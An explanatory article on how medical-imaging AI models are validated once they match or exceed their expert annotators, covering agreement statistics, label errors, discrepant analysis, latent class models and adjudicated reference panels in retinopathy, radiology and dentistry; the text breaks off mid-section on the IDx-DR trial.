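# How medical imaging and scientific AI systems were validated once they exceeded their expert annotators

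## How expert labels are made, and what it means for a model to exceed them

Medical-imaging AI models take an X-ray, tissue slide, scan or photograph of the eye and return a judgement about disease. To train most of them, experts, called annotators, label each image with the answer they believe is right, and a training program adjusts the model until its output matches those labels. From about 2016 onward, these models began to perform as well as the experts who had labelled their training images, and some surpassed them.

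That success made models harder to evaluate. While a model is clearly worse than its annotators, its agreement with them is a fair measure of its quality. Once the model is about as good as they are, any disagreement may be the model's mistake or the expert's. Researchers could not tell which from the agreement score, so they had to look for other evidence.

### From image to label

Diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, is a good example of how experts make labels. A screening clinic photographs the back of the eye. A grader searches the photograph for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls), haemorrhages and abnormal new vessels, and picks one of five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Moderate or worse counts as "referable", meaning the patient should see an ophthalmologist.

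Graders usually have only a flat photograph, in which some conditions do not show up well. Macular edema, or swelling at the centre of the retina, generally requires stereoscopic images or a cross-sectional scan (optical coherence tomography) to diagnose properly. Graders instead use a proxy, the fatty deposits called hard exudates. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) lists this among its key limitations.

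Chest X-ray labels come from two sources. Software can extract findings from the original radiologist's report, usually written with the patient's history to hand, or a radiologist can label the image afresh without the history. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of label on 650 X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images and, separately, the reports, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements about the images. Of the 794 findings labelled positive from the images, 469 (59%) were labelled negative from the reports. Of the 618 labelled positive from the reports, 245 (40%) were labelled negative from the images. Much of this discrepancy is not simply error. A radiologist who knows the history may write "consolidation", a specific filling of the air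 spaces, while one who sees only the image writes "opacity".

In a newer practice, a language model proposes the labels and radiologists check them. In the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), most of the radiologists' votes did not fully agree with the model's suggestions in 619 of 1,000 cases.

### How often readers disagree

Raw agreement flatters readers when most images are normal. Two readers who each call 90% of images normal, at random, will agree on 82% of them without looking at any. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, subtracts that chance level:

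kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two readers actually agree on 91% of the images, their kappa is 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) uses the convention that 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect.

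For retinopathy grading, Krause and colleagues put the range of published kappas at 0.40 to 0.65. Some of a spread like this can come from how kappa is calculated, because many studies use a weighted version that penalises small disagreements less than large ones. In the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study, an older trial whose figures are repeated in *Comparison of montage with conventional stereoscopic seven-field photographs*, graders agreed exactly on 53% of eyes and within one step on 88%. Their unweighted kappa was 0.42 and their weighted kappa was 0.65.

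Retina specialists also disagree when grading images for diabetic retinopathy. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists gave the same grade to 56% of images, split two to one on 39%, and chose three different grades for 5%. Agreement on chest X-rays varies more by finding. The two Cambridge radiologists reached a kappa of 0.67 for fluid around the lungs but only 0.15 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

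Disagreements between graders often have mundane causes. Dust on a camera lens can look like a microaneurysm. A small red dot may be a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, and if nothing else is wrong with the eye, the grader's choice between them determines whether the disease is graded mild or moderate. The written definitions of the grades are also ambiguous in places.

Readers can learn to agree through consensus meetings. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity* (2025), paired retina fellows reached a kappa of 0.91 after eight such meetings, with a senior specialist resolving their discrepancies. The meetings presumably removed real mistakes, but kappa would rise just as far if the fellows had merely picked up the senior specialist's habits. In the Cambridge data, close agreement between readers was clearly not enough to validate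 the labels. The two radiologists agreed almost perfectly about what the reports said on consolidation (0.94), yet the labels from the reports matched those from the images at only about 0.22.

### Scoring a model against a panel

Researchers score a model against a reference standard, which is their method for deciding the right answer in each case. Machine-learning papers often call this "ground truth", but *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes that reporting guidance now recommends "reference standard" where labels can be uncertain. A reference standard may be a biopsy, a later diagnosis, a panel's vote or one doctor's opinion. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, it was a single ophthalmologist grading the same photographs as the algorithm.

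The best-known early study in retinal screening set its test labels by vote. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a neural network at Google on 128,175 retinal photographs. Each photograph had three to seven grades from a pool of 54 US ophthalmologists and final-year trainees. For the main test, eight ophthalmologists independently graded 9,963 new photographs from US screening sites. The team chose these eight because they were the most consistent when grading the same image twice. An image counted as referable if at least half of the eight graded it that way, so a tie counted as disease.

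These are the counts for the 8,788 fully gradable images, with the algorithm at the stricter of its two settings:

| | Panel: referable | Panel: not referable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: referable | 617 | 150 | 767 |
| Algorithm: not referable | 66 | 7,955 | 8,021 |
| Total | 683 | 8,105 | 8,788 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the test flags, here 617 of 683, or 90.3%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, 7,955 of 8,105, or 98.1%. Both depend on the cut-off applied to the number between 0 and 1 that the network produces for each image. A lower cut-off catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. At the lower cut-off, sensitivity rose to 97.5% and specificity fell to 93.4%.

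The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.991 on the first set of photographs and 0.990 on a second set from three French hospitals.

One can also compute kappa from the table by treating the algorithm and the panel as two readers. They agree on 97.5% of images, compared with 84.9% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.84. A program that called every eye healthy would agree with the panel on 92.2% of images but have a kappa of zero.

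### Why the vote could not show superiority

The algorithm and the panel disagreed on 216 images, and all 216 counted as the algorithm's errors because the panel's majority vote defined the right answer. Under that definition, the majority has a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, and a model can at best match it. If half of the 150 "false alarms" were real early disease that most of the eight doctors had overlooked, the published scores would be the same.

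The eight ophthalmologists on the panel often disagreed. For images the panel voted referable, an average of 77.7% of the ophthalmologists agreed with the verdict, and all eight agreed on only 19.6% of these images. For the rest, average agreement was 97.4%. The standard was therefore least certain for diseased eyes, which screening programmes exist to find. Gulshan and colleagues warned that the algorithm might do less well on subtle findings that most ophthalmologists would not identify, and asked for further validation against a standard set by people who had not helped develop the algorithm.

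The design did allow a comparison with each of the eight ophthalmologists, and the algorithm's results were close to theirs. But this comparison has two opposing biases. It favours each doctor because the doctor's own vote helped set the standard. The algorithm may also have had an advantage, since it was trained on grades from the same pool of doctors and could have learned their shared habits. The published scores don't show which effect was larger.

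In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021) argue that a reference standard should be a widely accepted gold standard or, failing that, a proxy that closely tracks the clinical outcome. They accept comparisons with something weaker, such as one reader's impression, but argue that researchers should then report agreement with a comparative method rather than accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, because those terms imply that the model is correct.

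The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had set out much the same rule in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). Where no reference standard exists, it recommends the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. The calculations are the same, but the results are reported as agreement with the comparison method rather than as accuracy. According to the guidance, this distinction matters most when the new test is good. Agreement will be poor if the new test is better than the method it is compared with, but also if it is simply bad, and the FDA sees "no statistical solution" for working out which has happened.

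The rule is awkward to apply because somebody has to decide when a panel of experts qualifies. Chen and colleagues and the FDA both leave this to opinion and practice in the medical, laboratory and regulatory community. A vote of eight ophthalmologists might well qualify. Either way, a study that uses the vote as its reference cannot show that a model is superior to the panel, because no model can beat a true reference standard, and comparison with anything less measures only agreement. Evidence other than expert opinion can be uncertain too. Cabitza, Jurman and Molinari (2026) point out that laboratory and imaging findings, which people usually take as objective, vary with how staff collect and analyse them.

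### Three meanings of "exceeding the annotators"

A claim that a model outperforms experts may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the model beats individual experts when a panel decides the answer. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with the 13 regional graders of a national screening programme, some of them ophthalmologists and others trained nurses or technicians, while retina specialists supplied the reference grades. The graders caught 74% of referable disease at 98% specificity, and the algorithm caught 97% at 96% specificity. This large gap is probably real, but the scoring had a weakness. When the algorithm and the grader agreed on an image that the specialists did not adjudicate, the study counted their shared grade as correct.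 The FDA guidance warns against assuming that matching results are right, since both readers may be wrong, and against letting a new test's output shape the standard used to judge it, which tends to inflate the test's measured performance. This kind of comparison also cannot show that a model exceeds the panel's own judgement, and a model can win it just by being more consistent than an individual reader.

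The stronger claim that a model is more accurate than the expert panel has to be tested against evidence from outside the panel that is more informative than what the panel used. In macular edema, for example, graders may infer swelling from exudates in a photograph, while a cross-sectional scan of the same eye measures it directly. The scan can therefore show that the graders were wrong and a model was right. Adding more graders of the photograph could not show this, because they would all rely on the same proxy.

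The third claim is that the model predicts something no expert can see in the image. In April 2026, researchers at the Mayo Clinic published results for REDMOD, a model for detecting pancreatic cancer on abdominal CT scans that radiologists had originally read as normal. The researchers distinguish cancers that a radiologist missed from "visually occult" ones, which the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* describes as showing "no discernible mass even on expert re-review". The labels come from patients' later diagnoses, so they do not depend on anyone's reading of the scan.

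According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), REDMOD flagged 73% of the pancreatic cancers a median of 475 days before diagnosis, compared with 38.9% for two radiologists. Its specificity was 81.1%. The radiologists' figure may mean that some of the "invisible" cancers were partly visible, or that readers who suspect cancer in a test set flag scans on weak evidence. The model's false alarms matter more. HealthDay's *AI model IDs pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma at prediagnostic stage* (2026) describes an independent test set of 63 patients who later developed the cancer and 430 controls. At those rates, the model caught about 46 cancers and raised about 81 false alarms in a group where one person in eight had the disease. The cancer is far rarer among ordinary patients, so false alarms would outnumber true ones many times over, and the model could be of little use as a screening test even though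 it detects cancers that experts miss.

Researchers have used six main kinds of evidence to support claims like these: panels that discuss each case until they agree, better measurements of the same patient, the patient's later outcome, laboratory experiments (used to test predicted protein structures), prospective trials, and records from systems in routine use.

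## What a score means when the labels contain errors

The FDA warned that a new test can agree poorly with its comparison method because the new test is better. Simple arithmetic shows how large this effect can be, using only the prevalence of the disease and the reference standard's sensitivity and specificity.

### The apparent score of a perfect model

If 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, a reference standard with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity correctly labels 85 of them as diseased and misses 15. It also labels 45 of the 900 healthy people as diseased, so 45 of the 130 "diseased" labels are wrong.

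A perfect model flags exactly the 100 people who are ill. Only 85 of them are among the 130 with a positive label, so its apparent sensitivity is 85/130, or 65.4%. Of the 870 people labelled healthy, it clears 855, for an apparent specificity of 98.3%. Anyone who took the labels as true would conclude that the model misses about a third of the people who are ill.

The general formula follows the same steps. Write p for the prevalence, Se and Sp for the model's true sensitivity and specificity, and SeR and SpR for those of the reference. The people labelled diseased are the true cases that the reference catches, p × SeR, plus its false alarms, (1 − p)(1 − SpR). If the model's errors are independent of the reference's, the model flags a share Se of those true cases and a share 1 − Sp of those false alarms. Therefore:

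apparent sensitivity = [p × SeR × Se + (1 − p)(1 − SpR)(1 − Sp)] / [p × SeR + (1 − p)(1 − SpR)]

apparent specificity = [p(1 − SeR)(1 − Se) + (1 − p) × SpR × Sp] / [p(1 − SeR) + (1 − p) × SpR]

"Independent" here means that among diseased people, and separately among healthy ones, the model is no more likely to be wrong where the reference is wrong. Here are the scores of three models against the reference in the example:

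| Model | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 65.4% | 98.3% |
| As accurate as the reference, with independent errors | 85% | 95% | 57.3% | 93.6% |
| Copies the reference, mistakes included | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The copy's sensitivity is almost 35 points higher than the perfect model's. The perfect model's lead over an ordinary model with independent errors shrinks from 15 points to 8.

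A perfect model's apparent sensitivity is the share of positive labels that are correct, so it depends heavily on prevalence. With the same reference, it would be 94.4% if half the people had the disease and 14.7% if only 1% did. Label errors therefore lower measured sensitivity much more in a screening population than in a test set to which researchers have added many diseased cases.

### Working back to the true accuracy

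If the reference's error rates are known, one can solve these equations in reverse to correct a test's measured sensitivity and specificity. Sherwin (2022) derived the correction in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*. The work was prompted by a brain scan for dementia with Lewy bodies, which researchers had scored against clinical criteria with a sensitivity of only 83% and a specificity of 95%.

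In Sherwin's worked example, a test has an apparent sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 80% in 110 patients. If the reference has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, the test's corrected sensitivity is 91% and its corrected specificity is 86%. If the reference instead has 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the corrected sensitivity is 85%, and Sherwin reports a corrected specificity of 100%. The equations give 101.5% for that specificity, which is impossible. A result like this means that the assumed error rates are wrong, the errors are not independent, or chance has distorted a small sample.

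Researchers seldom know their reference's error rates precisely, but they can try a range of values. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* (2026), a validation of stroke-detection software on head CT scans, drew 50,000 plausible pairs of sensitivity and specificity for its consensus of radiologists, centred on 92% and 98%. It corrected the software's results for each pair and discarded any pair that implied a negative number of patients. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about the error rates, but it assumes that the software and the radiologists err independently.

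### When the model and the labels share mistakes

The assumption that a model's errors are independent of its reference's errors is doubtful when both depend on the same image. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a new test detects 80 of 100 infected people, while the reference detects 50 and produces no false positives. If the errors are independent, the new test detects 40 of those 50, and its apparent sensitivity is the correct 80%. With a correlation of 0.4 between the two tests' results among infected people, it detects 48 of the 50 and appears to have 96% sensitivity, although its true sensitivity is still 80%.

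Dentistry has unusually good evidence on how much disease an image can fail to show. Apical periodontitis is an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reports that a single digital X-ray of human cadaver teeth revealed only 27% of the lesions that pathologists found in the tissue. Yet 33 of the 44 AI studies it reviewed took their reference labels from a human reading of the same image the model used, and one did not explain where its labels came from.

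Alkhattab and Bokhary consider a model with a reported sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, measured against readers who catch 27% of lesions. If the model only reproduced those readers' judgements, it would catch about 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or 26%, of the lesions. They present this as a scenario and not a correction, since a real model might find some of the lesions the readers miss. They also cite one family of commercial software that had a sensitivity of 92.3% against two people reading the same X-rays, but 47.9% against specialists reading three-dimensional scans. The first evaluation covered only 60 teeth and the two evaluations used different patients, so the reference standard may not explain the whole gap.

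When the labels contain errors, an apparent sensitivity of 90% can be too low or too high, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Label errors usually make a good model look worse if they are independent of the model's own errors, but they make it look better if the two are strongly correlated.

### How a model can surpass the people who labelled its data

How much a model can improve on its annotators also depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose three readers each get 80% of cases right and err independently. All three are right on 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right on 38.4%, so their majority vote is right on 89.6%. A majority vote of nine such readers would be right on 98%.

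A model can learn the majority answer even if only one person labelled each training image. If 70% of readers would call a certain kind of red spot a haemorrhage, about 70% of such spots in the training set will have that label, and training pushes the model's output for them towards 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model gives the majority answer for all of these spots, while a typical reader gives it for 70% of them.

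Taking a majority vote helps less when readers make the same errors. If the three readers are always wrong on the same cases, their majority is right on 80%, the same as each reader alone. If half of each reader's errors fall on cases that every reader gets wrong, the majority of three is right on 86.9%, and adding more readers cannot raise it above 90%. Macular edema that does not show in a photograph is an example of a case that every reader would get wrong.

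*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which a model trained to imitate people can outperform each of them. The team tested these with simulated experts. They took a network of real-world facts and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that a language model could not already know the answers. Each simulated expert knew part of the network, and the team trained language models on sentences produced from the experts' knowledge.

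"Skill denoising" is the majority effect. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made scattered errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. A correct answer needed only more support than any particular wrong one, not an outright majority. The model also had to give its most probable answer every time, because sampling answers in proportion to its probabilities kept its accuracy close to that of a single expert.

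Voting fails if most people share a misconception, but a model can still do well through "skill selection" if people mostly write about what they know. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, this requires the more accurate expert on each question to be likelier, on average, to have supplied the training answer, when questions are weighted by the gap in the experts' accuracy. In the experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, yet the model approached perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they kept to their subjects. A medical labelling project that assigns images to readers at random cannot benefit from skill selection, because the better reader of a given image is no likelier to label it.

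"Skill generalisation", which means combining facts that no single expert knows together, worked less well. On questions that required linking two experts' knowledge, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which facts tend to occur together. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy above 60%, but at least one expert then knew each step.

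These experiments use much tidier data than medicine provides, and they test language models on facts, not image classifiers on scans. They do establish that a model trained to imitate annotators can outperform the best of them. The same conditions matter in weak-to-strong training, where a weaker model labels the data for a stronger one. Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call "skill discovery", which presumably would include learning a sign of disease that no annotator knows. REDMOD's developers needed labels from later diagnoses to train their model to detect such signs.

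*Discrepancy Ratio*, by Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, reports that their models exceeded even the best human experts on two medical-imaging tasks. Their measure compares a model's predictions with the annotators' labels, allowing for how much the annotators disagree with one another. A model that has learned the majority view could therefore score well even if the majority is wrong.

### Re-checking only the disagreements

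Researchers who doubt their labels often ask a senior expert to review the cases where the model and the label disagree. This saves a lot of work, but the resulting score overstates the model's accuracy, even if the senior expert is never wrong.

Suppose that 1,000 people have a disease. The model misses 100 of them, the reference misses 150, and 80 of these are people whom both miss. The cases divide like this:

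| | Reference: diseased | Reference: healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Model: diseased | 830 | 70 |
| Model: healthy | 20 | 80 |

The senior expert reviews the 90 disagreements and correctly finds disease in all of them. Nobody reviews the 80 people with disease whom both the model and the reference cleared, so they count as healthy. The study now has 920 known cases, of which the model caught 900, and reports a sensitivity of 97.8%. The true sensitivity is 90%, because the model caught 900 of the 1,000 people with disease.

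Shared errors cause most of this inflation. If the model and the reference had erred independently, they would have missed only 15 of the same people, and the reported sensitivity would have been 91.4%. The comparison between the two is more reliable. The reference caught 850 of the 920 known cases, and the ratio of 900 to 850 is correct however many cases both missed. Re-checking disagreements can therefore help show which of two readers catches more disease, but not how much disease either one misses.

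Statisticians call this method discrepant analysis. In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, Hadgu (1996) criticised its use in evaluating DNA tests for chlamydia, pointing out that the upward bias remains even when a perfect test settles the disagreements. Hadgu advised abandoning the method, but it has persisted. In *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, laboratory supervisors or directors reviewed only the images on which the software and the technologist disagreed. The comparison of a retinal algorithm with 13 regional graders had a similar flaw, since it accepted some shared grades without review.

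The remedy is to also review a random sample of the agreements, and to weight the results by how many cases each sample represents. Otherwise the study has a form of verification bias, the error that occurs when only some cases get the definitive test. The sample may have to be large. If the study included 9,000 healthy people along with the 1,000 diseased ones, the 80 hidden cases would be about 1% of the people both had cleared. A random sample of 500 would contain four or five of them, too few for a precise estimate.

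### Estimating accuracy without a gold standard

Readers' error rates can also be estimated when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, treat the true answer as hidden and infer it from the pattern of the observers' responses. The calculation can start by taking the majority vote as the provisional answer for each case. It estimates each reader's error rates from those answers, then uses the error rates to estimate the probability of disease in each case, giving more weight to the more reliable readers. These two steps repeat until the estimates barely change. Models of this kind are called latent class models.

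Estimating each reader's sensitivity and specificity, along with the prevalence, normally requires at least three readers. With R readers, there are 2R + 1 unknowns and 2^R − 1 independent counts, one fewer than the number of possible patterns of answers. Two readers therefore give three counts for five unknowns, while three readers give seven for seven. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found that two tests are enough if researchers apply them in two populations with different prevalences. This gives six counts for six unknowns, as long as each test is equally accurate in both populations.

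*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) applied a latent class model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three readers had checked the X-rays for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Scored against their majority vote, the readers missed 14%, 25% and 16% of cases. The latent class model estimated that they missed 24%, 36% and 25%. As in the Google retinal study, readers looked more accurate when scored against a majority vote that included their own. But the size of the difference is uncertain, because only 76 men had a positive majority vote and the model's estimates had standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points.

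The second reader seemed the least accurate of the three, but Walter and Irwig note that these results could also arise if the other two tended to make the same mistakes. With only three readers, there are no degrees of freedom left to test that possibility.

A latent class model that assumes independent errors treats agreement between readers as evidence of truth, which is a serious weakness when they all miss the same cases. Imagine that 20 of 100 diseased eyes look normal in photographs, and that each reader catches 85% of the other 80. Each reader's true sensitivity is 68%, but the latent class model would classify those 20 eyes as healthy and estimate 85%. If an AI system detected the disease in those 20 eyes, they would be counted as false alarms.

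Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated studies of 500 people and five tests, one resembling a bacterial culture and four resembling antibody tests. When the four antibody tests shared errors among infected people but the analysis assumed their errors were independent, the 95% interval for the culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of simulations. The estimate was too low because the culture disagreed with four tests that tended to agree with one another. An AI model's specificity could be underestimated in the same way if the model finds disease that all the human readers miss.

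Allowing for correlation among infected people raised the figure to 96.9%, but analysts working with real patients have to guess where the correlation lies. When Keddie and colleagues re-analysed tests on 320 patients in Thailand for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, the estimated sensitivity of culture ranged from 60% to 74% depending on the correlation they assumed. They still think a latent class model with the wrong assumption is much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. When they did treat one as perfect in simulations, the intervals for the antibody tests' specificity never contained the true value.

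### Splitting the results by how far experts agree

A simpler approach is to report a model's score separately for cases on which the experts agree and cases on which they don't. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, using a coin-toss model. If a typical expert sides with the majority 60% of the time, another expert scored against that majority should get about 60%, and has roughly a one in 60,000 chance of reaching 80% on 100 cases. Someone guessing at random between two answers would get about 50%, so it is hard to tell an expert from a novice on such cases. Where experts side with the majority 90% of the time, the expected scores are 90% for the expert and 50% for the guesser.

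The test used 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset. Five radiologists had set the labels by majority vote. Three others had read the same images, so the models could be compared with humans who had not set the labels. The general models tested included Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, both since superseded. The table gives Gemini 3's results as F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

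| Finding and reader | All images | Labellers split 3–2 | Split 4–1 | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices: radiologists | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Support devices: Gemini 3 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Enlarged heart: radiologists | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Enlarged heart: Gemini 3 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

On enlarged hearts, the model appears practically as good as a radiologist by overall score, but far worse on the images where the labellers were unanimous. The second result is fragile, because only about six of those 162 images were positive. The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is much firmer, because about 158 of the 345 unanimous images were positive. The model was 22 points behind on those 345 images, but slightly ahead on the 50 that split the labellers 3–2.

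Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared models with each other. Gemini 2.5 seemed better than Gemini 3 on the images where annotators split 3–2 and worse on the images where they were unanimous. On one set of language questions, four models were 50% to 61% accurate where annotators split 3–2, and 69% to 89% accurate where they were unanimous.

The researchers also analysed about 200,000 mammograms, but this evidence is weaker because they had no independent doctor's reading. They simulated one by drawing at random from the labels used to set the standard. Where the doctors had agreed, every draw matched the standard and the simulated human scored 100%, so the larger gap between human and model on those mammograms was partly a result of the method.

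Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting results in this way whenever experts score poorly, which they define as below 80% for yes-or-no questions. They also want studies to report the number of cases and the share of positives in each group. This is good protection against mistaking a weak model for an expert one. It helps less with a model that is better than the experts, because its advantage would lie mostly in cases where the experts disagreed or were all wrong. When they disagreed, the label is not much more reliable than a coin toss, and when they were all wrong, a correct answer from the model counts as an error.

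## Panels of experts who discuss a case until they agree

In adjudication, experts re-examine disputed cases instead of settling them by a majority vote of their initial grades. Typically, three specialists first grade every image independently. They then discuss the images on which any of them differ, either in a meeting or by taking turns to review them online, and can change their grades. They continue until all three agree, and the agreed grade becomes the reference standard.

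Some reading centres use a senior grader instead of a discussion. In *Comparison of Standard 7-Field, Clarus, and Optos Ultrawidefield Imaging Systems*, two readers at the Wisconsin Reading Center graded each set of retinal images, and a senior grader decided whenever their grades were at least one step apart. This is presumably quicker, but the label on a disputed image is one person's opinion.

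Like discrepant analysis, neither procedure re-examines the images on which all the readers initially agreed, so mistakes they all made stay in the labels.

### What discussion changed in retinal grading

Krause and colleagues, most of them at Google, measured how much discussion adds to a vote. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs from diabetic screening clinics, then settled every disagreement, partly in live sessions and partly in their own time. Three ophthalmologists outside the panel graded the same photographs. The table shows how well each reader detected moderate or worse retinopathy, judged against the specialists' final consensus.

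| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Individual retina specialists, before discussion | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority of the retina specialists, before discussion | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Individual ophthalmologists | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Krause and colleagues' algorithm | 97.1% | 92.3% |

After discussion, the panel found moderate or worse disease in 210 photographs. The specialists' initial majority vote had missed 25 of these, so a model scored against that vote would have been marked wrong for detecting them. Across all five grades, discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs and raised it on 97 of these. The effect was greatest for mild disease. Of the 125 eyes that the panel finally graded mild, the majority had first graded 58 healthy.

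A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the panel's consensus, to identify the mistakes involved. The most common was a missed microaneurysm, in 69 cases. In another 39, the readers differed over whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact such as dust, and the ophthalmologists had usually graded too high. In a further 30, microaneurysms and haemorrhages were confused. These counts don't isolate the effect of discussion, because the panel members also had more specialised training than the ophthalmologists.

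The specialists also found through discussion that they were applying different rules. For macular edema, some had counted hard exudates within two optic-disc diameters of the centre of the retina, while the protocol specified one. They corrected this and agreed on more precise boundaries between retinopathy grades. All three said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors typically do in everyday practice.

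A panel that refines its own definitions might arrive at a standard that nobody else would reproduce. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested this by having five panels of three retina specialists adjudicate the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person. The other four worked online, reviewing each disputed image in turn until they agreed. Agreement between the in-person panel and the online panels, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.921 to 0.963. The two online panels that used a rubric based on specific image features needed fewer rounds to agree, but their final grades were not consistently closer to those of the in-person panel.

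The consensus therefore depends little on which specialists are on the panel or whether they meet. This would be expected if discussion removes slips and idiosyncratic readings, since somebody on the panel will usually have seen the missed microaneurysm or know the usual rule. But separate panels would also agree if they shared a mistaken belief. Discussion cannot correct a belief that every member holds or reveal disease that the photograph doesn't show.

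### What adjudicated labels did for the algorithm

Adjudication is slow, so Krause and colleagues used it on only 3,737 of their development images, about 0.22% of the total. They trained the network on the other images, with ordinary labels, and used the adjudicated ones to choose settings such as image resolution. Measured against the consensus, the AUC for moderate or worse disease was 0.986, compared with 0.942 for the earlier model of Gulshan and colleagues. (Krause and colleagues give the earlier figure as 0.934 in the journal's abstract.)

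It is hard to say how much of this gain came from adjudication, because the team also used a much larger training set, a newer network design and sharper images, and did not report a comparison model tuned on ordinary labels.

The evidence that adjudication improved the measurement itself is better. The earlier model shrank each photograph to 299 pixels across, so a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less. At 779 pixels across, it fills about seven. Measured against the consensus, the higher resolution raised the AUC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984. Measured against the specialists' majority vote, the gain was only about 1%, probably because the majority had missed many microaneurysms, so detecting them did little to raise the model's score. A team relying on the vote could easily have decided that higher resolution wasn't worth the extra computing.

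The final algorithm missed 6 of the 210 diseased eyes, while the specialists' vote before discussion missed 25. It also raised 123 false alarms, compared with 10 for the vote, because the team had chosen a cut-off that favours sensitivity. Krause and colleagues described the algorithm as on par with individual specialists, which seems fair.

In a large screening programme, experts can adjudicate only a sample of the images. In *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Han and colleagues applied an algorithm to 736,083 retinal images from a national programme in China. Its sensitivity was 79.6% when measured against the programme's labels. Two ophthalmologists then reviewed a random sample of the disagreements without seeing either the label or the algorithm's answer, and a senior colleague decided the cases on which they differed. Of 880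 images that the graders had called referable and the algorithm had cleared, 560 (64%) were found not to be referable. Severe short-sightedness was the most common reason for the graders' mistake. Of 2,710 images that the graders had cleared and the algorithm had called referable, the graders had wrongly cleared 140 (5%).

Applying these error rates to all the disagreements raised the algorithm's estimated sensitivity to 92.1%. But this was discrepant analysis again, and nobody reviewed the 632,457 images that both the graders and the algorithm had cleared. If 1% of those showed referable disease, the algorithm's sensitivity would be about 80%, almost the same as the original estimate.

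### A panel with better images than the algorithm

A panel can also be given more information than the model. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) did this in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which tested IDx-DR, software that decides without a clinician interpreting the image whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy. (It is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*.) The trial enrolled 900 people at ten US primary care practices who had diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff with four hours' training took two photographs of each eye for the software.

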